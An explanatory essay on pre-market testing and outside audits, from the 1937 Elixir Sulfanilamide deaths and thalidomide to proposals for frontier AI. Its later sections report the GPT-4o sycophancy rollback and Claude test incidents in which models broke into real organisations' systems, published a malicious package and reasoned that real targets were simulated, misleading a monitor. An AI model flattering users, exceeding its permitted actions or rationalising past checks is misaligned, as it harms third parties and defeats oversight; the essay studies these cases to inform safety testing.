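# Testing before release and outside scrutiny in industries whose failures harm third parties

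## Why harm to third parties leads to testing before release

Pre-market testing is testing that a product must undergo before it can be sold or released. Governments require it for new medicines, airliners and many medical devices, and researchers and officials have proposed it for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most products can be sold without it. If a new chair collapses, for example, buyers can return it or sue. The products that must be tested first tend to be those whose failures can injure many people at once, including people who never chose the risk or had no way to judge it. In the United States, the requirement for drugs resulted from the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937.

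### The 1937 poisonings and the 1938 Act

Doctors had safely used sulfanilamide as a tablet and a powder to treat streptococcal infections. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Cole Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. Massengill sent out 633 shipments, starting in early September (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

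Diethylene glycol causes kidney failure. The victims, many of them children with sore throats, were ill for one to three weeks before they died. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) reports 105 deaths, and *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, in The Scientist, reports that 34 of the dead were children.

Physicians in Tulsa gave the first warning when they reported deaths to the American Medical Association on October 11. The association had to wire Massengill to ask what the product contained, and its own laboratory then identified the poison. When inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reached the company, they found that it already knew of the danger. It had sent telegrams asking more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to return the product, but without saying that it could kill. The FDA insisted on a second, blunter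 message and assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search. They and their helpers recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons distributed, and patients had drunk the rest, a little under six gallons.

Only the product's name was illegal. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require a safety test, and the FDA could seize the product only because "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and this one contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no authority to recover it. The firm's owner denied responsibility, saying he had met "a legitimate professional demand" and could not have foreseen the result. But medical journals had already reported that the solvent was toxic, and a few simple tests on animals would have shown it.

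By then, a bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, a chapter of the FDA's official history. The bill would have let the government seize a drug because it was dangerous, rather than because its label misused a word. But it might not have prevented the poisonings, because it did not require anyone to test a drug before it was sold. Legislators added that requirement after the deaths, and it became section 505 of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938).

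Under section 505 nobody could ship a new drug across state lines without an effective application. The applicant had to supply full reports of its safety investigations, the drug's composition, a description of the manufacturing methods, the proposed labels and any samples the government asked for. The Secretary of Agriculture, who then oversaw the FDA, had sixty days to respond and could extend the period to 180. If the Secretary did nothing, the application took effect. But the Secretary had to refuse it if the tests were inadequate, if they showed the drug to be unsafe, or if they simply did not show it to be safe. The last of these grounds changed the most. Before 1938 the government had to find something wrong with a drug already on sale, whereas afterwards a lack of evidence was enough to keep the drug off the market. (US Congress added a requirement of effectiveness in 1962, after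 the thalidomide disaster.)

### Third parties, hidden information and haste

Third-party harm is harm to people who did not make, sell or choose to use a product. Economists call it a negative externality because it falls on someone outside the sale, so neither the buyer nor the seller accounts for it. For example, a car with bad brakes may hit a pedestrian, or an aircraft may crash into a family's house. Buyers may still be satisfied with the product, so the maker cannot rely on falling sales to reveal the danger.

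The elixir only partly fits this definition, because almost everyone it killed was a patient who took it or a child whose parents gave it. Ballentine's account describes harm to a third party in the strict sense only once, and only as a possibility. A woman in East St. Louis told an inspector that she had destroyed her bottle. When he pressed her, he learned that she had thrown it out of the window into an alley. He found it there unbroken, with enough left to kill any child who picked it up.

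The patients who died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide had no practical way to know it was dangerous. The maker knew, or could easily have found out, what the medicine contained and how it affected the kidneys, but the label did not mention the solvent. One Mississippi doctor lost six patients to it after prescribing the same drug in other forms for years. Because such patients choose a product without knowing its risk, they are more like third parties than like buyers who understand what they are buying. The case for testing before release therefore rests on two separate grounds, that users often cannot know the danger and that third parties cannot refuse it.

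Competition seems to have discouraged safety testing in 1937, though a firm known for safe products might be expected to win customers. Sulfanilamide was not patented, and Global Health NOW's *Elixir Sulfanilamide* describes several companies rushing capsules and tablets to market that year after a favourable article in a medical journal. According to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, one trade magazine of the time saw no excuse for the solvent except competitive advantage. A firm that paused for animal tests would have borne their cost alone and reached the market late, and its customers could not have told its liquid from an untested one.

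*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models this incentive. A new product is either good or bad, and nobody initially knows which. If released, a good product brings society a gain *G* and a bad one a loss *L*, but the firm earns the same profit *v* from either. Let *q* be the probability that the product is good. If a released product could never be withdrawn, release would be worth *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L* to society on average, which is positive only when *q* exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). With an illustrative gain of 10 and loss of 90, release benefits society on average only if the product is more than 90 percent likely to be good. Because the firm earns *v* either way, no test result could change its decision, and testing would only reduce its profit. In the model, an unregulated firm therefore releases at once and never withdraws.

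The assumption that profit is the same either way is a strong simplification. Even in 1937, selling a poisonous product hurt a company's business, and Massengill recalled its product. Reputation and lawsuits narrow the gap between the firm's interest and society's, and part of the later disagreement is about how much they narrow it.

### The vocabulary of control

Ex ante control consists of rules that apply before release, such as the 1938 requirement that a drug have an effective application. Ex post control applies after release and includes recalls, such as the hunt for bottles in October 1937, as well as liability and fines. A single law can contain both, as Section 505 did by also requiring the Secretary to suspend an application if later clinical experience showed the drug to be unsafe.

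Whoever decides on release can approve a harmful product (a false approval) or reject a beneficial one (a false rejection). An official would have made the first mistake by clearing the elixir and the second by refusing sulfanilamide itself. Sulfanilamide saved many patients, including President Roosevelt's son, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018). With a given set of tests, requiring stronger evidence makes false approvals rarer but false rejections more common, so reducing both requires a better test.

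An external audit is an examination of a firm's product, records or practices by someone outside the firm, such as an accountant who checks a company's books before investors rely on them. Unlike pre-market testing, it can happen at any time and can cover the organisation as well as the product.

An intervention threshold is a measured level, agreed in advance, at which a stated action must follow. In the model of Henry and colleagues, a regulator can commit to withdrawing a product the first time *q* falls to a fixed value, even if the timing is inconvenient or the regulator is lobbied not to act.

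### Frontier AI models and evaluations

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions or operating a computer. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

The boundary of frontier AI is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. California's Senate Bill 53 instead covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A count of operations is easier to write into a statute. Brundage and colleagues prefer capability because it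 bears more directly on risk, and developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power during use, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

An evaluation is any activity that measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. For instance, evaluators might ask a model the laboratory questions a novice would need answered to grow a dangerous pathogen, and have experts score the replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, reports that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. An evaluation does not by itself stop a release, so its counterpart in 1937 would have been the animal test rather than the Secretary's refusal.

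The conditions behind the elixir poisonings closely resemble those in AI. According to the same report, developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose along the way and how their models did on internal tests, but outsiders often do not. Many of the harms fall on third parties, such as people whose faces appear in fabricated sexual images made by systems they may never have used. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. For cases where the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends evaluating systems before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the means of rollback and shutdown ready.

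### Four existing arrangements

Regulators of other dangerous products have divided the work of testing, deciding and correcting in different ways. Later sections compare the four arrangements below.

| Product | Who tests | Who decides on release | What happens after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, United States | The maker runs the studies and reports them | The FDA approves or refuses | The FDA watches for reports of harm and can withdraw its approval |
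| Aircraft, United States | The maker, whose own staff do many of the checks on the regulator's behalf | The Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design | The same agency can order repairs or ground a fleet |
| Medical devices, European Union | The maker gathers the evidence; for most devices above the lowest risk class, a notified body (a private organisation that an EU state has designated) assesses it | The notified body grants or withholds a certificate, without which the maker may not sell | The notified body audits the maker again at intervals; national authorities can take a device off the market |
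| Cars, United States | The maker | The maker, by declaring that the car meets federal standards (self-certification) | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests cars already on sale, investigates defects and can order a recall |

Harm to third parties is one explanation for why governments play a larger part in auditing some industries than others. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all of them American. Public bodies did more of the work where third parties could be badly harmed, where the risks were uncertain, and where checking was costly or involved sensitive information. In civil aviation, officials are heavily involved in designing the checks, gathering the evidence and judging it. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and officials supervise only the auditors.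 The comparison does not measure how well any of the regimes works.

Henry and colleagues explain the pattern by the product's benefits instead. Drugs bring society large benefits that their makers cannot charge for. In their model, regulators should therefore rely on approval and protect makers from lawsuits that might deter them from developing the drugs at all. The two explanations have the same implications for drugs, but would have different ones for a product that endangers bystanders and mainly benefits its buyers.

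### Where supporters disagree

People who favour outside control of dangerous products disagree about what tests before release can show. Animal tests would have revealed within days that diethylene glycol was poisonous, but for general-purpose AI the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use.

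Researchers also disagree about who can examine a firm without coming to depend on it. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under strict rules of independence, while Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical evaluations. Public bodies can also depend on the firms they examine; the FDA, for example, pays for its reviews partly with industry fees. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the technology industry, counts this as a serious weakness.

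Even when a reading crosses an agreed threshold, people may not act on it if acting has become expensive. Delay also harms patients when a good drug arrives late. The policy analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, warn that FDA-style licensing of algorithms is a recipe for "technological stagnation".

The last dispute is over how well AI models fit any of the four arrangements. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's approach applies best to particular applications, such as a diagnostic tool with a stated use. It doubts that the approach can work for the underlying general-purpose model, because nobody can list the model's possible harms in advance.

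## Why late discovery costs more as capability rises

Late discovery means learning about a product's dangerous property only after the product has reached people. It happened with Elixir Sulfanilamide, where the number of deaths was limited partly because Massengill had distributed so little of it. A rough formula shows what the cost depends on:

Cost of late discovery = (failure rate × harm per failure × number exposed × time until withdrawal) + cost of reversal

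The time until withdrawal includes the time people take to notice a problem and the time they take to act on it. The cost of reversal is what the maker and users lose by giving up the product.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a product fails once a month for every 10,000 users and each failure does $1,000 of harm. With a million users, it fails 100 times a month. If the maker withdraws it after six months, the failures will have done $600,000 of harm. Now suppose a more capable successor fails at the same rate, but each failure does ten times the harm, ten times as many people use it, and the maker takes a year to withdraw it. The harm is $120 million, or 200 times as much.

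Neither figure includes the cost of reversal, which can exceed the harm. If 2,000 businesses had built the first product into their work and each spent $1,000 replacing it, reversal would cost $2 million.

The formula is only a first approximation, because it treats the terms as independent. People may discover faults sooner in a product with many users. Economists disagree about how fast to adopt a risky technology largely because they disagree about this effect.

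### How capability affects each term

Harm per failure tends to rise when a system can do more on its own. A chatbot that only writes text can hurt people through what they read and then do, while a system that operates a computer can also delete files or break into a network. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei argues that Claude Mythos Preview, made by his company Anthropic, showed that frontier models can disrupt the financial sector and critical infrastructure. He thinks biological risks may soon follow. Anthropic would have to undergo the testing he proposes, but it also gains when customers believe its models are powerful.

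The number of people exposed can grow very quickly, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) notes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that OpenAI's ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after launch, faster than any earlier technology. A more capable model also has more uses, so more people have a reason to adopt it. Third parties are exposed too, such as a company whose network the system attacks.

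As models become more capable, their failures can become harder to notice, which delays withdrawal. Almost anyone can see that a garbled answer is wrong, but it may take an expert to find the error in a fluent one. Failures are also harder to notice in models that recognise when someone is testing them.

A technology becomes harder to reverse as people come to depend on it. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives examples of easy and hard reversals. Governments replaced leaded petrol, even though the alternative cost more at the time. Nuclear power was harder to redirect. Heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer, but the light-water design was used in nuclear submarines, and private companies then developed it for power stations. By the time safety became a public concern, the other designs had fallen far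 behind.

A developer cannot withdraw an AI model after publishing its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), because anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. In 1937, by contrast, the FDA's inspectors could go from shop to shop and collect the bottles.

But greater capability does not have to raise the total harm. If a company runs a model only on its own servers, it can replace the model for every user at once, which no drug or car maker can do. A more capable system may also fail less often. In the invented example, the successor would cause no more harm than the first product if it failed once in every two million user-months. Gans adds that further research can improve a harmful technology until its benefits outweigh the harm, so society would want to keep using it even after learning of the danger.

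### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In terms of the formula, reversal is easy at first, but nobody knows the failure rate or the harm per failure. By the time people have learned both, they may already rely on the technology.

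Amodei says Anthropic faced this dilemma in 2023 and 2024. The company expected that AI might eventually help people make biological weapons, but did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. It concluded that detailed rules written then might impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers. It therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, so that legislators would know more when they wrote stricter rules. Amodei now thinks it is time for those stricter rules, and wants mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block a release.

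Someone still has to look for the harm, and firms may prefer not to. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can investigate its product's harms early, but only by taking resources away from developing the product. The regulator can investigate only once the product is on the market. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator would allow a product with unknown effects, so the firm does not look for harm because it would gain nothing and risk a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator would ban a product with unknown effects, and the firm could avoid the ban by revealing the harm. But under the rules that give the regulator the right incentives, the fine would take all of the firm's profit, so it does not look in this case either.

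In the paper's model, a government can encourage firms to investigate early only by accepting some bad decisions later, such as bans without proof of harm. The model assumes the government cannot require testing before release. It helps explain why firms might not search for harms voluntarily, but it cannot show whether requiring them to search would work better.

### Two models of when to wait

Economists have studied whether society should wait for more information before adopting a technology that may be dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

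Let *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ be the quality of the old and new technologies, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ their growth rates. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ the rate at which it would then arrive, and η the chance that a sector cannot switch back. A disaster does damage of δ*Q*ₙ in each affected sector, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. In the simplest case, where the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch only when

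*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − 1)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss, which is the chance that the disaster strikes and the sector cannot switch back, multiplied by the sum of the output the old technology would have produced and the lasting damage from the new one.

Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that the new technology will ever cause one, so more sectors should switch to it over time, starting with the least dangerous. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is still about 8 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

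In the model, faster improvement in a technology makes slower adoption optimal for two reasons. Damage is assumed to rise in proportion to the technology's quality, so faster growth means a worse disaster. And when benefits grow almost as fast as society discounts them, a short delay sacrifices little. The result is therefore sensitive to the numbers chosen. The example discounts the future at 4 percent, and optimal adoption falls to zero as the growth rate approaches that figure, so the 60 years should not be read as a forecast. The paper acknowledges a huge amount of uncertainty about the right values. The result also depends on the assumption that damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits in every sector. Without this assumption, faster growth can favour faster adoption.

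Firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. The paper suggests taxing its use, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models a regulator that first allows or blocks an activity. If the activity goes ahead, everyone learns whether it is good or bad for society, and the regulator can then order the firm to undo it at a cost *k*. In this model, the regulator should block the activity at the start only if it is harmful on average and *k* is above a certain level.

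Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a product has a 40 percent chance of bringing society a gain of 10 in the first period and a 60 percent chance of a loss of 10. The second period lasts twice as long, so the gain or loss there is 20. The expected result of the first period is a loss of 2. If the regulator then keeps a good product and withdraws a bad one, the expected value of the second period is 8 − 0.6*k*, where *k* is the loss from undoing a bad product. Allowing the product is therefore worth 6 − 0.6*k* overall, which is positive if *k* is below 10. In that case the regulator should allow the product even though it will probably turn out to be harmful, because the information gained in the first period is worth more than the expected loss.

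If *k* is above 20, the regulator will not withdraw even a product that everyone knows to be bad, because undoing it would cost more than the remaining harm. A firm that wants to keep its product on the market may therefore try to increase *k*. An example from the paper is Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which American and European regulators approved in 2014. The European Commission had thought that combining the two services would be technically difficult. Facebook later integrated them substantially, which made a break-up more expensive.

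However, the threat of later reversal can discourage a firm from starting something that would benefit society on average. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find cases where the regulator should promise not to reopen its decision.

### Gans's reply

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a technology's danger over time, whether or not anyone uses it. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harm only through use. He shows that the case for delay depends heavily on which kind of learning applies.

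His model has two periods. Using the technology fully brings a benefit *b* in each period, and with probability μ it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The more widely people use it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any damage before the second. If they adopt it fully and can still reverse the decision, its expected value is

*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*

where δ is now the weight given to the second period. The last term is the benefit of continuing if the technology proves harmless. With a benefit of 10, damage of 30 and a 40 percent chance of harm, the first period brings an expected loss of 2. If both periods count about equally, the second brings an expected gain of 6. Society should therefore adopt the technology at once, even though it expects to lose by it at first. Waiting would save the 2 but teach nobody anything.

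The table gives Gans's results for how the chance to learn changes the best level of adoption in the first period, compared with having no such chance. An optimist here is someone who, before learning anything, expects the benefits to exceed the damage.

| How people learn of harm | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; faster for some pessimists |
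| Through tests or the passage of time | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

Gans differs from Acemoglu and Lensman on whether people must use a technology to learn its effects, and on whether they can stop using it later. Ottaviani and Wickelgren agree with Gans that the effects emerge only through use, which is why the cost of reversal matters so much in their model. The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman say they chose their assumption about learning mostly for simplicity, and that early use might help people learn, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. Gans accepts that testing in advance works for drugs and building materials, but doubts that it works as well where the harm depends on how people respond, as with a social media algorithm that seems harmless in a short trial.

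Gans's point also changes the result of the cost formula. Suppose people recognise a problem only after 500 failures. At one failure per 10,000 user-months, a product with a million users reaches 500 failures in five months, and a product with ten million users does so in half a month. If each failure does $1,000 of harm, both have done $500,000 of harm by then, so faster spread has added none. But if withdrawal takes another month, the smaller product causes 100 more failures and the larger one 1,000. Wide use is therefore most dangerous when withdrawal is slow, or when an injury appears long after the exposure that caused it.

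### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT wrote "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (DeepLearning.AI).

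OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday its staff could see something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This reversal was quick and easy, which fits Gans's argument well, but the exposure was still large. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If all of them had used the update for five days, exposure would have been about 83 million user-months, nearly 14 times as many as in the first invented example. The real number was lower because the release was gradual. The total harm is unknown because nobody has published a failure rate or an estimate of the harm.

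The case also suggests that use doesn't always reveal harm. OpenAI had already tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But people often enjoy flattery, so their approval was a poor measure of the danger. OpenAI had made the same mistake in training, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that shaped the model. It thinks this helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check.

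Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it chose to rely on the favourable user data rather than this vague evidence. It later called that decision wrong and promised to let such concerns block future launches, even when the metrics are good.

OpenAI noted that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A flattering answer can do serious harm when someone asks whether to stop taking medication, but does little when the question is about a spreadsheet. The harm from each failure can therefore rise as people trust a product with more important decisions, even if it fails no more often.

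### The Claude test incidents

The formula counts only from release, but in 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models had harmed outsiders during tests it ran before release. In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model tries to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing company gave them access.

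Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models under test broke into real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Mythos 5 then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real.

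None of these organisations had bought Claude or agreed to take part, so the harm fell on third parties. The harm was small compared with what such attacks can do, but the delay in discovering it was more troubling. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic identified them on July 24, after OpenAI's disclosure of a similar case prompted it to check. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the attacks. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

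Rare failures are easy to miss in a large volume of tests. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards. The company does not give the sample's size. A random 1 percent sample of the runs would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six.

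The models' own reasoning could also mislead the people and programs checking them. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic later ran one of its automated monitors on the transcript, it flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, compared with about half when the written reasoning was removed. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, largely because it took such statements at face value. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

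These incidents weaken the contrast between learning in a laboratory and learning through use. Testing diethylene glycol in a laboratory could not have poisoned someone in another town, but a model that can attack computer networks can do harm during testing unless the testers isolate it properly. Anthropic believes that isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so the risk is a reason to secure the tests rather than skip them.

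Later models do not necessarily fail more often. Anthropic built a simulated version of a test that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these results predict behaviour outside a simulation, but thinks additional training on respecting boundaries explains some of the improvement. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with some early exercises of this kind, but released another without them because its staff found the released version much more usable and its tests showed only a small decline. It now considers that decision a mistake.

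Correcting the problem also interrupted other work. Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused some of the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. It then added monitors that can stop a model as it tries to leave a test environment.

A tester in Britain caught similar behaviour much sooner. On July 28, 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test. It found that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, starting three days earlier, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The attempts failed and did no known harm, according to the institute's technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

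## Approval by a public authority, as with drugs

American drug regulation increases the number of people exposed to a new drug in stages, to limit the harm if a danger is discovered late. The drug is tested first on animals, then on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds or thousands of patients under observation. Only afterwards can it be released to the public, and the FDA can refuse to approve that release.

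Supporters of this arrangement think the maker should have to prove that a drug is safe and does some good, because the maker has the data and earns the profits, while patients cannot find out for themselves. They want a public body to judge the proof because it does not profit from the sale. If the proof falls short, the drug stays off the market, even if nobody has shown it to be harmful. Every drug has side effects, so the FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the use described on the label.

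### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The 1938 Act only required proof of safety, and an application took effect if the government did not respond in time. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that a German firm had sold since 1957 and that doctors also gave for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Oldham Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier.

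Kelsey thought the safety data were inadequate. She had sixty days to object, and each time the deadline approached she declared the application incomplete, which restarted the sixty days. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking the drug. She then asked Merrell for evidence that it would not harm a fetus. The company contacted her or her superiors about 50 times to press for a decision. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to missing and shortened limbs in newborns, and the German maker withdrew the drug within days. Merrell dropped its application in March 1962. The drug injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

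Seventeen American children had the injuries characteristic of thalidomide, some of them because their mothers had obtained the drug abroad. Companies could hand out unapproved drugs for research without telling the FDA, and Merrell had given more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,000 doctors. Many of the doctors kept poor records, and patients often did not know that the drug was experimental.

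Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on drug prices in 1959, and witnesses told him that companies charged high prices for medicines that nobody had shown to work. His bill was making little progress until newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress then strengthened it, and President Kennedy signed it in October. The law required companies to supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations, and to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people. Researchers generally had to obtain consent. The FDA also had to approve each application explicitly, so a drug could no longer reach the market because an official had missed a deadline.

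The thalidomide disaster is an odd argument for requiring proof of effectiveness, because the drug worked as a sedative and the 1938 Act already let the FDA refuse it as unsafe. The new rules on human testing addressed the disaster more directly. A good argument for requiring proof of effectiveness is that a useless drug still has side effects, and a patient who takes it may go without one that works.

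The FDA also applied the new standard to drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone, with help from panels of the National Academy of Sciences. By 1984 it had ruled on 3,276 products and found 1,051 of them, nearly a third, not effective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for decades without discovering that they were ineffective.

### One candidate's path to the pharmacy

A company developing a drug for high blood pressure first gives it to animals, usually a rodent and a larger species such as dogs, to learn which organs it damages and at what dose. The company then takes the highest dose that did the animals no harm, converts it to the human equivalent, and commonly starts human trials at no more than a tenth of that amount.

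The company then sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal results, the manufacturing method and a plan for the first trial. The agency has 30 days to object. If it does not, and an ethics committee also approves the trial, the trial may begin, though the agency can halt it later.

The table follows 1,000 candidates from their first human trial. The success rates come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (an industry association) and two data companies. The rates count each use of a drug separately.

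| Stage | Typical number of people | Main question | Share that go on | Left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 80, usually healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? | 52% | 520 |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and at what dose? | 29% | 150 |
| Phase III | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Does it work, and do the benefits outweigh the harms? | 58% | 87 |
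| FDA review | No new participants | Does the evidence justify sale? | 91% | 79 |

About one drug candidate in thirteen reaches the market. Phase II trials have the highest failure rate, about 71 percent, because they are usually the first real test of whether a drug helps patients. The FDA eventually approves most of the applications it receives, so companies abandon nearly all the failed candidates before applying. They would drop some of these even without the FDA, since a drug that plainly does nothing is hard to sell, but they also consider what evidence the agency will want.

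Before phase III, the company usually meets the FDA to discuss what the trial must show. The blood-pressure trial might randomly assign 2,000 patients to the new pill or an existing one, without telling the patients or their doctors which pill each patient received. The company chooses the main outcome and the method of analysis in advance, so that it cannot pick the most flattering result afterwards. An independent committee may stop the trial early if the results cross an agreed limit.

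Blood pressure is a surrogate endpoint, meaning a measurement used to predict a benefit that patients care about, such as avoiding strokes. A trial that measured strokes directly would take much longer. The FDA accepts blood pressure because many earlier trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. A drug can improve a less well-studied surrogate without helping the patient.

If phase III succeeds, the company submits a new drug application. The application contains data on individual patients as well as summaries, so the FDA's statisticians can redo the analysis. Doctors, pharmacologists and chemists at the agency examine the rest. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trials and compare patients' records with the data the company submitted. They may also inspect the factory. The agency can ask a committee of outside experts for advice on a difficult decision,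 but it does not have to follow that advice.

The FDA then either approves the drug or sends a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company may correct them and apply again. Approval includes the exact wording of the label, which gives the drug's uses, doses, warnings and main trial results. The company may advertise the drug only for the uses on the label, but doctors may prescribe it for other uses, including ones that nobody has properly tested.

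After a drug goes on sale, the company must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning of them. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to order further safety studies. The agency can also require new warnings or withdraw its approval, normally after offering the company a hearing. Companies usually remove a dangerous drug themselves, as Merck did with the painkiller Vioxx in 2004.

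Withdrawing a drug's approval can be slow when the company resists. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on the condition that a further trial confirm its benefit. In 2019 that trial found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, the company contested it, and the approval ended only in 2023.

Regulators therefore learn more about a drug's risks after approving it. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* followed 560 new drugs for a median of 12.1 years after approval. The FDA took safety action on 130 of them, or 23 percent, through a withdrawal, a stronger boxed warning or a safety notice. Most of these actions left the drug on sale, so the figure is not a rate of mistaken approvals.

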